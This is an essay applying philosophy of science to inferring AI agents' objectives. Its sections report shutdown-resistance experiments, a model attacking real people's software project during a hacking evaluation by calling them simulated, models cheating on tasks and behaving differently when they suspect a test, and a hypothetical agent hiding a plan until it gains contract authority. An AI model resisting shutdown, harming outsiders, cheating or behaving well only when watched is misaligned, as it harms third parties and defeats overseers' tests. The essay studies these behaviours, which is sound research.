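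Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favor one of two rival accounts even when both make the same predictions. Evidence can support a claim that doesn't predict it, if a more general theory connects the two. For example, magnetism in old rocks supports claims about past climates because the theory of continental drift implies both. An analyst could train ten more booking agents by the same procedure and test them on bookings where price and grade favor different choices. If all ten pursue grades, that supports the conclusion that the original agent does too, although "this agent wants high grades" implies nothing about the others. This support is no stronger than the support for the general claim that this training produces agents that pursue grades. The test also gives no evidence against the perverse account, since one can give a perverse account of all ten as well.

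### When the observer chooses the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn by designing the environments in which an agent acts. In their maze example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square *x*, choosing one that crosses square *y* when it can. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at *y*. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new maze, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a fifth, choosing *y* at 4 steps over *x* at 11 means that *y* is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, as much as *x*.

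Their main result concerns an observer who can make any action lead to any state with any probability. Such an observer can recover the agent's reward function to any desired accuracy, except for the choice of zero and the size of the unit, which affect no choice anywhere. The procedure has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
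2. The observer then values every other state with the lottery method of the previous section, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent between staying there and a lottery over the best and worst states.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, the procedure needs about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the lotteries.

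The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, which requires it to know the odds of each lottery. Its reward function must be the same in every environment but must not be constant across states, since an agent with no preference between them may do anything. The observer must see what the agent would do in every state, not just the path it takes. Rewards must depend only on the state the agent reaches, which excludes the previous section's shaped rewards because they also depend on the state it leaves. The assumption of optimal behavior excludes the agent that wants high prices but picks badly. An observer who applied the procedure to that agent would wrongly conclude that it wants low prices.

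The observer also has to supply the list of states. If the list describes rooms by price and chain but leaves out their position on the page, the procedure can't reveal that an agent chooses by position. Stanford's worry therefore remains even for an observer who fully controls the environment.

Amin and Singh also studied a less powerful observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried inferring the rewards from each of 100 mazes on its own, with a range of settings for the inference method. Even the best combination of maze and settings got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average. For an observer who can run several experiments, they recommend choosing each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this is nearly as efficient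 as the best strategy.

Arghal and colleagues think the assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Such an agent makes mistakes and may not believe what the observer tells it about the odds.

### The same record with different beliefs

In the medical example of Bellot and colleagues, the goal is already known to be as many recoveries as possible, but two sets of beliefs, models A and B, fit the same records and lead to opposite prescriptions. The table shows how this happens with five equally common types of patient. The records include each patient's blood pressure, coded 0 or 1, but not their type. Each cell in the last three columns gives the result of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

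| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results, A and B | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model A | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails, works | Fails, works | Fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails, works | Fails, fails | Works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | Works, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works, works | Works, works | Works, works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
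| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Under usual conditions, the models agree on everything, so an AI with either model will prefer treatment 1. If a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A will still prefer treatment 1, but an AI with model B will prefer treatment 0. The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5. The second drug changes these patients' blood pressure, and the records include none of them with a blood pressure of 1.

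An analyst could easily misread the AI's choice as evidence about its goal. If the analyst's beliefs resemble model A and the AI picks treatment 0, the AI will seem to want something other than recoveries.

Bellot and colleagues prove when such a choice is predictable. They assume that the AI's beliefs about what each treatment does match the training environment and that the AI picks the treatment it expects to work best. An analyst can then rule out a treatment in the new environment if and only if some other treatment would do better under every set of beliefs that fits the record.

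In the table, the records show what happens to the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, but the AI could believe anything about the other 60 percent. Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, so its success rate with blood pressure fixed at 1 must be between 40 and 100 percent. Treatment 0 works only for type 4 among those patients, so its rate must be between 20 and 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so the analyst can't rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90 percent of patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Suppose also that patients who had it and recovered made up 60 percent of everyone given treatment 1 and 30 percent of everyone given treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 60 percent of the time and treatment 0 at most 40 percent, so the analyst could rule out treatment 0.

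The AI's record reveals more when the new environment is closer to what the AI has already experienced. Records from several environments narrow the ranges further. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, no record rules out any choice. Telling the booking agent that "the grading rules have changed" would therefore be a poor test, because its response would depend on its guess about the new rules.

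Their main results assume that the analyst knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, the analyst needs to know how closely that notion follows recorded recoveries. In the original example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4. If the analyst knows only that the AI counts at least 90 percent of recorded recoveries as successes, this limit rises to 0.64. If nothing links the AI's notion of health to recorded recoveries, the limit is 1, and the record does not constrain the AI's choice.

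### Coins, keys and thermostats

The best-known experiment that separated two goals in a trained agent used CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier. In 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on thousands of levels with the coin always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted its training equally well. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it but still avoided obstacles, so a general loss of skill does not explain the result. The result is strong evidence against "get the coin", but it fits other descriptions, such as "keep moving right" and "reach the wall at the end". Randomizing the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels made the agent run past the coin much less often.

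The same team trained another agent to open chests with keys, in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected more than it could use. Arghal and colleagues found a weaker version of this behavior in a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a grid drawn in text. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached its destination in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. On a map with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

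An agent that had collecting keys as an objective in itself would presumably collect them more than 17 percent of the time when doing so took little effort. The model may instead have assumed that a key mentioned in its instructions must be useful, or it may have been distracted. Telling the model that the key opens nothing would test the assumption. If it then stopped collecting keys, it had probably misunderstood their use. If it continued, collecting keys might be one of its objectives, or the keys might be distracting it.

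Levine suggests a more drastic test, changing what the agent's actions do. If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will chill the room, because it responds to falling temperatures by turning on whatever it controls. A person who wanted a warm room and knew about the rewiring would turn the air conditioner off. If an agent still reaches the same result after many such changes, that is good evidence that it keeps track of what its actions do and uses this to reach that result. Failure is harder to interpret, since a person who didn't know about the rewiring would also end up cold.

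### Did the models want to survive?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a shutdown experiment of this kind. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave language models simple math problems. Partway through, the models were told that their computer would shut down before they had finished, and some interfered with the shutdown. In early results, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

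Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This clarification should not have changed the behavior of a model whose objective was to survive.

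The Palisade team answered by testing more models and wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Clearer instructions often reduced interference with shutdown but did not eliminate it for every model, and one model interfered in up to 97 percent of runs under some prompts. Models also interfered more when told they would never run again. But this wording might prompt a model to act out a familiar story about machines that fear death. Conversely, compliance with a clear instruction doesn't prove that a model has no wish to survive, since the instruction might outweigh a weak wish.

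A third explanation is the Palisade team's, that the models interfered to complete their task. The table gives the simplest predictions of each explanation, assuming that the model has only one objective.

| Objective | Work remains, priorities unclear | Work remains, shutdown clearly comes first | No work remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay running | Interferes | Interferes | Interferes |
| Finish the problems | Interferes | Interferes | Allows shutdown |
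| Follow instructions | May interfere | Allows shutdown | Allows shutdown |

Clarifying the priorities separates the objective of following instructions from the other two, but it can't separate survival from finishing the problems. Shutting the model down after its last problem would separate those two. The original dispute was mostly about the first two columns, where the results suggest that ambiguity explains much of the interference but not all of it. Those results are weak evidence for a general drive to survive.

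### A false belief as an excuse

A more serious incident could have come from either a harmful objective or a false belief. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Its written reasoning described these people as simulated. If the model believed that, it might have been willing to attack only targets it thought were part of the exercise.

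Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing the information the model had. During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. To the summary from just before the attack, the team added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with all its tools simulated, or asked it about the maintainer.

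It took about four additions before the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed run. With a section telling it not to attack as well, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the answers reflect what the model believed while working, a false belief can't explain the attacks. But the model might have reached a different conclusion during the task than it did when asked directly. Järviniemi and colleagues favor an explanation that covers both possibilities, in which the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning and accepted bad arguments that would let it carry on. Across the models they tested, all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect the underlying motive was to complete the task, but they had no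 information about the model's training and call their evidence indirect.

### When the agent suspects a test

All these experiments assume that the agent believes the situation is what it appears to be. In the earlier test where the evaluators start to reward comfort, an agent that wants high grades should book the spa hotel. But if it suspects that the analyst is checking for this behavior, and that the real evaluators will mark it down for chasing grades, it will book the cheapest room, just as an agent that wants low prices would. If it recognizes every such test, the two descriptions will predict the same choices in all of them and differ only where the agent thinks nobody is checking.

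Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility of an alignment test, a check on whether a model behaves as its developers intend, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The team therefore can't say whether the improvement came from better objectives or better detection of tests.

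In the same experiment, neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver harmful code, but their stated reasons differed. Opus 5.5's reasoning contained mainly objections that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's contained mainly practical obstacles. If those reasons are accurate, making the attack easier should change GPT-5.5's behavior but not Opus 5.5's. An analyst could run that test, though Opus 5.5 might recognize it as a test too.

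A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured substantially improved their results, while giving them a false account of what it measured made their results substantially worse.

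This fits the earlier point that an agent pursuing grades has to know what earns them. But it would also fit an agent that tries to do what is asked and treats the stated purpose of the test as part of the request. One could separate the two explanations by telling the agent that the test rewards something its user has clearly forbidden.

Models also differ in how they respond to being told that their behavior is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behavior. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's means that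 its cheating rate with the line can't be taken as its rate without it.

A model that suspects a test poses no problem for the experiment if it would have behaved the same anyway, so researchers need to distinguish noticing a test from acting differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers report too little about how noticing a test affects behavior. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. According to cheema, the company gave almost no indication of how much the model's behavior had changed, or in which direction.

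Measuring how suspicion of a test changes a model's behavior requires comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. Researchers often sort the runs by reading the model's written reasoning, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. The method may also become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the models UK AISI tests before release. If a model's reasoning stops showing whether it suspects a test, analysts will find it harder to tell whether its good behavior comes from a good objective or from a bad one it is hiding.

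## Is it enough that a description fits everything observable?

A goal description could pass every test anyone ran and match everything the agent ever did. Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science gives a reason not to draw the conclusion many people would draw, that the description has identified the agent's objective, and to ask whether anyone needs that conclusion.

### Reading a theory literally without believing it

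Van Fraassen presented *constructive empiricism* in *The Scientific Image* (1980) as an alternative to scientific realism. Realists, as he describes them, think science aims at literally true theories and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. Van Fraassen thinks science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, or right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is adequate. A physicist can therefore use a theory of electrons without having an opinion on whether electrons exist.

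Van Fraassen's view differs from instrumentalism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, he reads theories literally. Their claims are true or false, and if a theory implies that something exists, no interpretation may remove that implication. An instrumentalist could treat "the agent wants the cheapest room" as shorthand for "the agent usually books the cheapest room", with no further claim that could be true or false. Van Fraassen would take the sentence to be about a want that the agent either has or lacks, but would see no need to decide which.

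He also demands more of a theory than Friedman does, since the theory has to be right about everything observable, not only what it is meant to explain. If the price description predicts every booking but gets the agent's emails to travelers wrong, it can still satisfy Friedman, but it isn't empirically adequate.

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is a view about the aim of science, and it doesn't forbid anyone to believe more than that aim requires. He considers a physicist who believes in electrons perfectly rational, but thinks physics doesn't require this belief.

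### What a description would have to fit

Van Fraassen's exact definition treats a theory as a family of models, each a way the world could be if the theory were true. Some parts of each model represent observable things. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable parts of at least one model match the structure of all the measurement results. In Newton's mechanics, for example, a model gives every planet a true motion through absolute space, but only the differences between those motions have to match what astronomers measure.

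A model of the price description would include the agent's unobservable want and beliefs about prices, along with the observable requests, listings and bookings. Since the description needs only one model that matches the observations, an analyst can explain a surprising booking by saying the agent misread a price, much as Duhem's physicist can blame an instrument. But the same model must also fit every other observation. If the agent's confirmation email gives that price correctly, it is much harder to maintain that the agent misread it.

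"All the measurement results" can mean several things, which Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, carefully separates.

| What the description must fit | For the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Everything observed so far | The 1,000 logged bookings |
| Everything anyone ever observes | Those, and every later booking that somebody checks |
| Everything observable that actually happens | Every booking it ever makes, checked or not |
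| Everything observable that could happen | Every booking it would make in any possible situation |

Van Fraassen means the third row. A reproduction test covers part of the first row, and Hricko points out that the most anyone can show is that a theory fits the data collected so far. Suppose the agent will make a million bookings and the description matches 1,000 of them, chosen at random, without error. A standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the description fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of the million. That allows nearly 3,000 failures, while an adequate description can't have any.

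Fitting whatever people actually observe is a more modest aim, but the philosopher Gideon Rosen showed what is wrong with making it the main aim of science. Suppose an archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and controls the last site where more might be buried. If the archaeologist wants only a theory that fits everything people actually observe, the safest plan is to destroy the site. By the same reasoning, a developer whose description fits the log should cancel the remaining tests. Hricko keeps the modest aim as one of several, which can include seeking new observations.

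In *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), John Norton objects to van Fraassen's own aim on different grounds, arguing that the whole view rests on a deep skepticism about learning from experience. Van Fraassen has written that he doesn't think induction exists "in any form". If so, 1,000 matches give no reason to expect the next one, and Norton complains that van Fraassen offers no guide to which theories deserve acceptance. Van Fraassen admits that believing a theory adequate goes far beyond the evidence. He replies that believing it true goes further still, and that taking the smaller risk doesn't oblige anyone to take the larger one.

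An auditor can use the distinction between adequacy and truth without sharing the skepticism. The auditor can treat a random sample of bookings as evidence for a forecast about the other bookings, but not as evidence that the description is true.

### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for scientific realism in 1975. He argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were false. One could argue similarly that a goal description a few sentences long could hardly reproduce thousands of an agent's choices without stating what the agent is trying to achieve.

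Van Fraassen attributes the success of scientific theories to selection. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the survivors have "latched on to actual regularities in nature". Their success is therefore unsurprising, and they could still be false about what lies behind those regularities.

The search for goal descriptions is a quick version of this competition. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 descriptions that predict an annotator's choice between two answers no better than chance. On 100 recorded choices, the best description will typically match about 66. The analyst picked it for its score, so the score can be explained without assuming the description is true.

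On new records, that description would fall back to about 50 percent. A description that keeps its score on new records captures a real regularity, but it may still be wrong about the objective. All three booking descriptions keep their perfect scores as long as K stays cheapest, but at most one can be right about the agent's only objective. At least two are therefore false, and the way hotels set their prices is enough to explain why they still fit.

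Putnam's argument has more force when a description succeeds in kinds of cases that played no part in choosing it. Suppose an analyst chose the score description using the ordinary log, and it then correctly predicted the $80 listing with the hidden fee, the spa hotel and the agent's response to several later changes in grading. Selection on the log doesn't explain why this description kept working when the other two failed. Van Fraassen can say that it captures a wider regularity, and he denies that every regularity must have a true explanation behind it. That position is consistent, but a developer who wants to stop the agent from chasing grades has to change whatever produces the regularity, which is hard to do without some view of what that is.

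### The best of a bad lot

People often infer that the best explanation they have is probably true. In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen objects that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Choosing well from a list helps only if the truth is on it, and he sees no reason to think that people are privileged to hit on the right range of explanations.

The objection applies directly to a list that a language model has written. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the agent's objective is on the list. Tests then make one description ten times as probable as all the others on the list combined. If the tests haven't changed the 40 percent, that description's probability is ten elevenths of it, or about 36 percent, so it is still probably false.

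The analyst could test whether the language model is good at making lists by trying it on agents whose objectives are already known. Findeis and colleagues did something like this with their invented annotator, and the model came close to the rules about cats, green and lemon. Such a test provides evidence about the list, but only for the kinds of objectives researchers think to plant. It also doesn't help if the records leave out something that matters, such as where each room appeared on the page.

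Van Fraassen also argues that giving a hypothesis extra credit for being the best explanation makes a person's probabilities incoherent. Suppose an analyst thinks the agent is equally likely to want low prices or to take the first room listed. The analyst shuffles a list of three suitable rooms, and the agent books the cheapest. An agent that wants low prices would certainly do this, while one that takes the first room would have a one-in-three chance of doing it. The analyst's probability that the agent wants low prices should therefore rise from 50 to 75 percent. If the analyst then raises it to 85 percent because wanting low prices is the more satisfying explanation, the new figure no longer follows from the starting probabilities. An analyst who thinks satisfying explanations are more often true should have started above 50 percent.

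Van Fraassen regards simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to use a theory, but denies that they are signs of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2007 experiment by Tania Lombrozo in which people chose between explaining a patient's symptoms by one disease or by two together. Most preferred the single disease until they learned that the pair was ten times as likely. An analyst who reads a log and sees one goal where there are two habits may be making the same mistake. A language model that has learned from human writing may share this preference for a single cause.

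### Are activations observable?

If an adequate theory must be right about everything observable, it matters whether the inside of an AI system counts as observable. While a neural network processes an input, its units compute numbers called *activations*, which researchers can record and change, as Geiger and colleagues did with *h*₁ and *h*₂.

Van Fraassen counts something as observable if a person in the right place could perceive it with unaided senses. Jupiter's moons are observable because a person who traveled there would see them, but an electron isn't, because no one could see it from anywhere. What people can observe depends on the human body, so he leaves it to science to determine exactly what is observable.

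In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen suggests thinking of scientific instruments as machines that make new phenomena rather than as windows. He compares what they show to rainbows. Several people can photograph a rainbow, but each camera places it somewhere different, and there is no colored arch in the sky. He calls such things "public hallucinations". Some do picture real objects, as a tree's reflection in water does, but we can compare the reflection with the tree. He says nobody can make that comparison for a microscope image of a single-celled creature, so one may remain agnostic about the creature.

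By this standard, the electrical states in a chip are unobservable, but a printout of activations is observable. A theory of how the agent works therefore has to fit the printouts as well as the bookings, which again requires proposing which numbers stand for prices and which stand for the agent's objective.

The line fits software badly, though. Like the activations, the booking log is a computer record that the analyst reads from a screen. Someone could watch a traveler check in at the hotel, but activations are easier to confirm than most things seen through instruments, because anyone with the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, can recalculate them on another machine. For a network as small as the one with *h*₁ and *h*₂, they could do this with pencil and paper. So there is little reason to be agnostic about the activations themselves, but a label such as "the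 agent's desire for low prices" is still doubtful.

Norton's *Experience generalized* offers a standard that suits this case better. Norton argues that experience has authority because an unbroken physical connection links it to the thing observed, and that human sense organs are only one way to make that connection. In his earlier chapter, he notes that some migratory birds sense the earth's magnetic field. Van Fraassen's view would justify believing in the field if people could sense it too, yet compasses may map it better than the birds do. By Norton's standard, an accurately recorded activation would count as evidence in the same way as a booking.

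### Looking and interfering

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking objects that van Fraassen pictures the scientist as someone who only looks. People learn to see with a microscope by doing things. For example, a biologist pushes a fine glass needle through a cell wall, turns a screw and watches fluid come out of the tip. Doing this makes it much harder to doubt that the cell is there.

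Hacking adds an argument from coincidence. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, and his teacher Richard Skaer suspected that the microscope was producing them. Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny lettered metal grid so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with an electron microscope and then by fluorescence. The two methods rely on almost entirely unrelated physics, yet the dots appeared in the same places, so Skaer concluded that the microscope was not producing them.

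Hacking's further example is the grid, which manufacturers draw large, shrink photographically and coat with metal. Every kind of microscope then shows the same letters that someone drew in ink. Hacking thinks it absurd to doubt that the finished grid has that shape, since people made it that way. Van Fraassen replies that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the shrinking worked. He again denies that persistent similarities, such as the agreement between microscopes, must have a true explanation.

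Van Fraassen's reply seems strained when applied to a metal grid, but it applies well to planted objectives. Researchers sometimes train a goal into a model and then check whether their methods can find it, much as one might check a microscope with a grid. If a method for reading activations reported a liking for affordable things in the first of Li and colleagues' two cheese models, the method would appear to have succeeded. But the researchers have no large version of the goal to compare with the one in the model, as a grid's manufacturer does, and their evidence that training planted this liking, rather than several habits with similar effects, comes mainly from the model's behavior.

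Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods aren't independent. Two programs that learned to label activations from the same examples are more likely to share a mistake than two methods that rely on electron beams and fluorescence.

Even successful interference may show only that something is there. Hacking says that people comparing the photographs didn't need any idea what the dots were, and that they could never learn this from microscopy alone. He also grants that someone could count everything seen with a light microscope as observable and keep the rest of van Fraassen's philosophy. His larger claim is that unobservable entities are real when scientists carefully manipulate them to study something else. In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller finds the reasoning behind this claim elusive and sets out five readings, one of which is that it isn't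 an argument at all. If changing an activation leads to a different booking, that is good evidence that the activation affects the choice, but calling the activation a want requires further evidence about what it does.

### Cases that never arise

An empirically adequate theory has to fit only what actually happens. In *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism?* (2000), James Ladyman argued that this causes a problem with the word "observable". Calling a distant moon observable seems to mean that people would see it if they were close enough, even if nobody ever goes. That is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that may never occur. But van Fraassen denies that counterfactuals are objectively true or false, while insisting that there are objective facts about which things are observable. Ladyman argued that these two views are inconsistent. And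 if van Fraassen did accept facts about mere possibilities, Ladyman saw little reason for him to withhold belief in electrons.

Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, reply that a counterfactual is true or false only relative to what the speaker holds fixed. "If you had looked in that drawer you would have seen the letter" is true because the letter is in the drawer and because of ordinary facts about light and eyesight, not because of facts about other possible worlds. They also describe a neighbor of van Fraassen's who studied which gun flashes soldiers could see at night. The neighbor's results would specify flashes by actual properties such as brightness and duration, even though "visible" sounds like a word about possibilities. They say observability is a factual matter of the same kind.

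Ladyman answered in 2004 that this isn't enough for things nobody ever observes. The ordinary facts about eyesight come from cases that occurred. Applying them to a case that didn't occur requires supposing that they are laws and not just a pattern in what happened.

This dispute matters in practice to an auditor. Suppose the booking agent always books the cheapest suitable room, and the company is considering whether to let it sign contracts. The agent could be described as wanting low prices, or as wanting chain K to prosper and waiting for the authority to sign so that it can commit the company to K for ten years. If the company never grants that authority and the agent never otherwise reveals such a plan, both descriptions fit everything that ever happens. They are then both empirically adequate, so van Fraassen's standard cannot rank them.

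The company can't wait to see which description is adequate, because its own decision determines whether the case where they differ ever occurs. It needs to know what the agent would do if given the authority. The last row of the table, which van Fraassen leaves out, is therefore the one that matters.

The comparison with the letter in the drawer is encouraging for software. The agent's weights are already fixed, and together with the input and ordinary facts about computers they determine what it would do, or how probable each action would be. The auditor can often find out by giving a copy of the agent a simulated contract. The case then occurs, and Monton and van Fraassen make the same point about laboratory experiments, which turn possible phenomena into actual ones. But if the agent can tell the simulated contract from a real one, the auditor still needs a claim about a case that hasn't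 occurred.

Their account also explains how two people can answer such a question differently without disagreeing about the agent. In one of their examples, someone asks whether a bomb would have exploded if you had pulled the pin. You say no, because you would have disarmed it first. The questioner held fixed that the bomb was live, but you didn't. Similarly, an auditor may ask whether the agent would favor K if it could sign contracts, and a developer may say no, because the company would retrain it before allowing that. The developer is then describing the retrained agent, while the auditor asked about the current one. Auditors should therefore state what they hold fixed, including the weights, the monitoring and what the agent has been told.

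Ladyman seems to be right on the philosophical point, at least about audits. An auditor who relies on a copy's behavior has to assume that the program would run the same way in a case that never comes up. That assumption goes beyond what actually happens, though it may not require a theory of possible worlds.

### Acting on a description without believing it

For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to keep working with it, describing new phenomena in its terms and betting that they will fit. A travel manager who accepts the price description would use it to plan next year's budget, answer questions with "it's looking for the lowest price" and try to explain an expensive booking without giving up the description. The manager can do all this while remaining agnostic about whether the agent wants anything.

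Most goal descriptions don't qualify for acceptance in this full sense. The principles that Clifford and colleagues tested missed more than a third of new choices, so nobody could believe they were adequate. Scientists also work with theories that they know don't fit all the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that acceptance comes in degrees, so a person can mostly accept a theory that fits most of what it covers. That seems reasonable, as long as the person knows where the theory fails to fit.

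Paul Teller suggests that wholehearted acceptance is just belief. Van Fraassen replies that if one statement can be true while another is false, a person who sees this can believe the first without believing the second. He adds that belief and acceptance call for different reasons. It makes no sense to believe in angels only because the idea is comforting, since comfort doesn't make angels more likely, but convenience can be a good reason to use a theory. Similarly, a short description that new staff understand at once is worth accepting for that reason, but being easy to understand isn't evidence that it states the agent's objective.

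Acceptance without belief works well for the budget, because the manager will notice within weeks if the forecasts go wrong and can change the description. Van Fraassen says that our safety lies in correcting errors quickly, not in being free of them. But a mistaken ten-year contract with K can't be corrected quickly. Before giving the agent authority to sign one, the company has to form an opinion on how likely the agent is to favor K, even though none of the agent's bookings has ever depended on whether it does. Suppose a bad contract would cost $2 million and the new authority would save $50,000 in staff time. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of such a contract is below 2.5 percent. Van Fraassen gives people a good deal of freedom in how far their beliefs go beyond their evidence, but a company that has to justify its decision to others can't appeal to that freedom.

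The attitude also fails when the question is what the agent wants. Van Fraassen can set aside truth about unobservables because he thinks science succeeds without it, but an audit meant to identify an objective fails if its description of that objective is false, however well the description predicts. The person who hears the result also may not know whether the speaker believes it. When the manager tells a traveler that the agent "wants to save you money", the traveler will probably assume the manager believes it.

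## Is there a fact about what an agent wants beyond the best description of what it does?

Van Fraassen takes the claim "the agent wants the cheapest room" to be about something that may or may not lie behind the bookings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues instead that if we can reliably predict an agent by treating it as wanting low prices, then it does want low prices, and nothing further has to be true of it. On this view, a good enough description of what the agent does always captures its objective.

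### Predicting by reasons

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its materials and the laws of physics. The second is to assume that it does what it was designed to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring on time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third is to take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this third way.

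If fitting a description in terms of beliefs and desires were enough to have them, everything would have them. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, so they predict nothing new. Saying that a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap fails for the same reason.

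A cleverer observer might not need the intentional stance. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so predict share prices without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. It would be odd if brokers had beliefs only when we were the observers. Dennett's reply is that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to take it.

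### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few strays, the sender can describe the bars and list the strays in far fewer bits, whereas a random picture has no shorter description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, even if nobody has found that description.

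The same arithmetic applies to an agent that makes 1,000 bookings, each from eight suitable rooms, if the receiver already has the listings. Naming each room takes 3 bits, so the raw record takes 3,000. The sentence "books the cheapest suitable room" takes about 256 bits at 8 bits per character. If the agent departs from it 20 times, listing the exceptions adds about 260 bits, because each takes about 10 bits to identify the booking and 3 to identify the room. The total is about 516 bits, roughly a sixth of the raw record. Adding "but misreads yen" would take another 136 bits, so it shortens the total only if it accounts for at least 11 of the exceptions.

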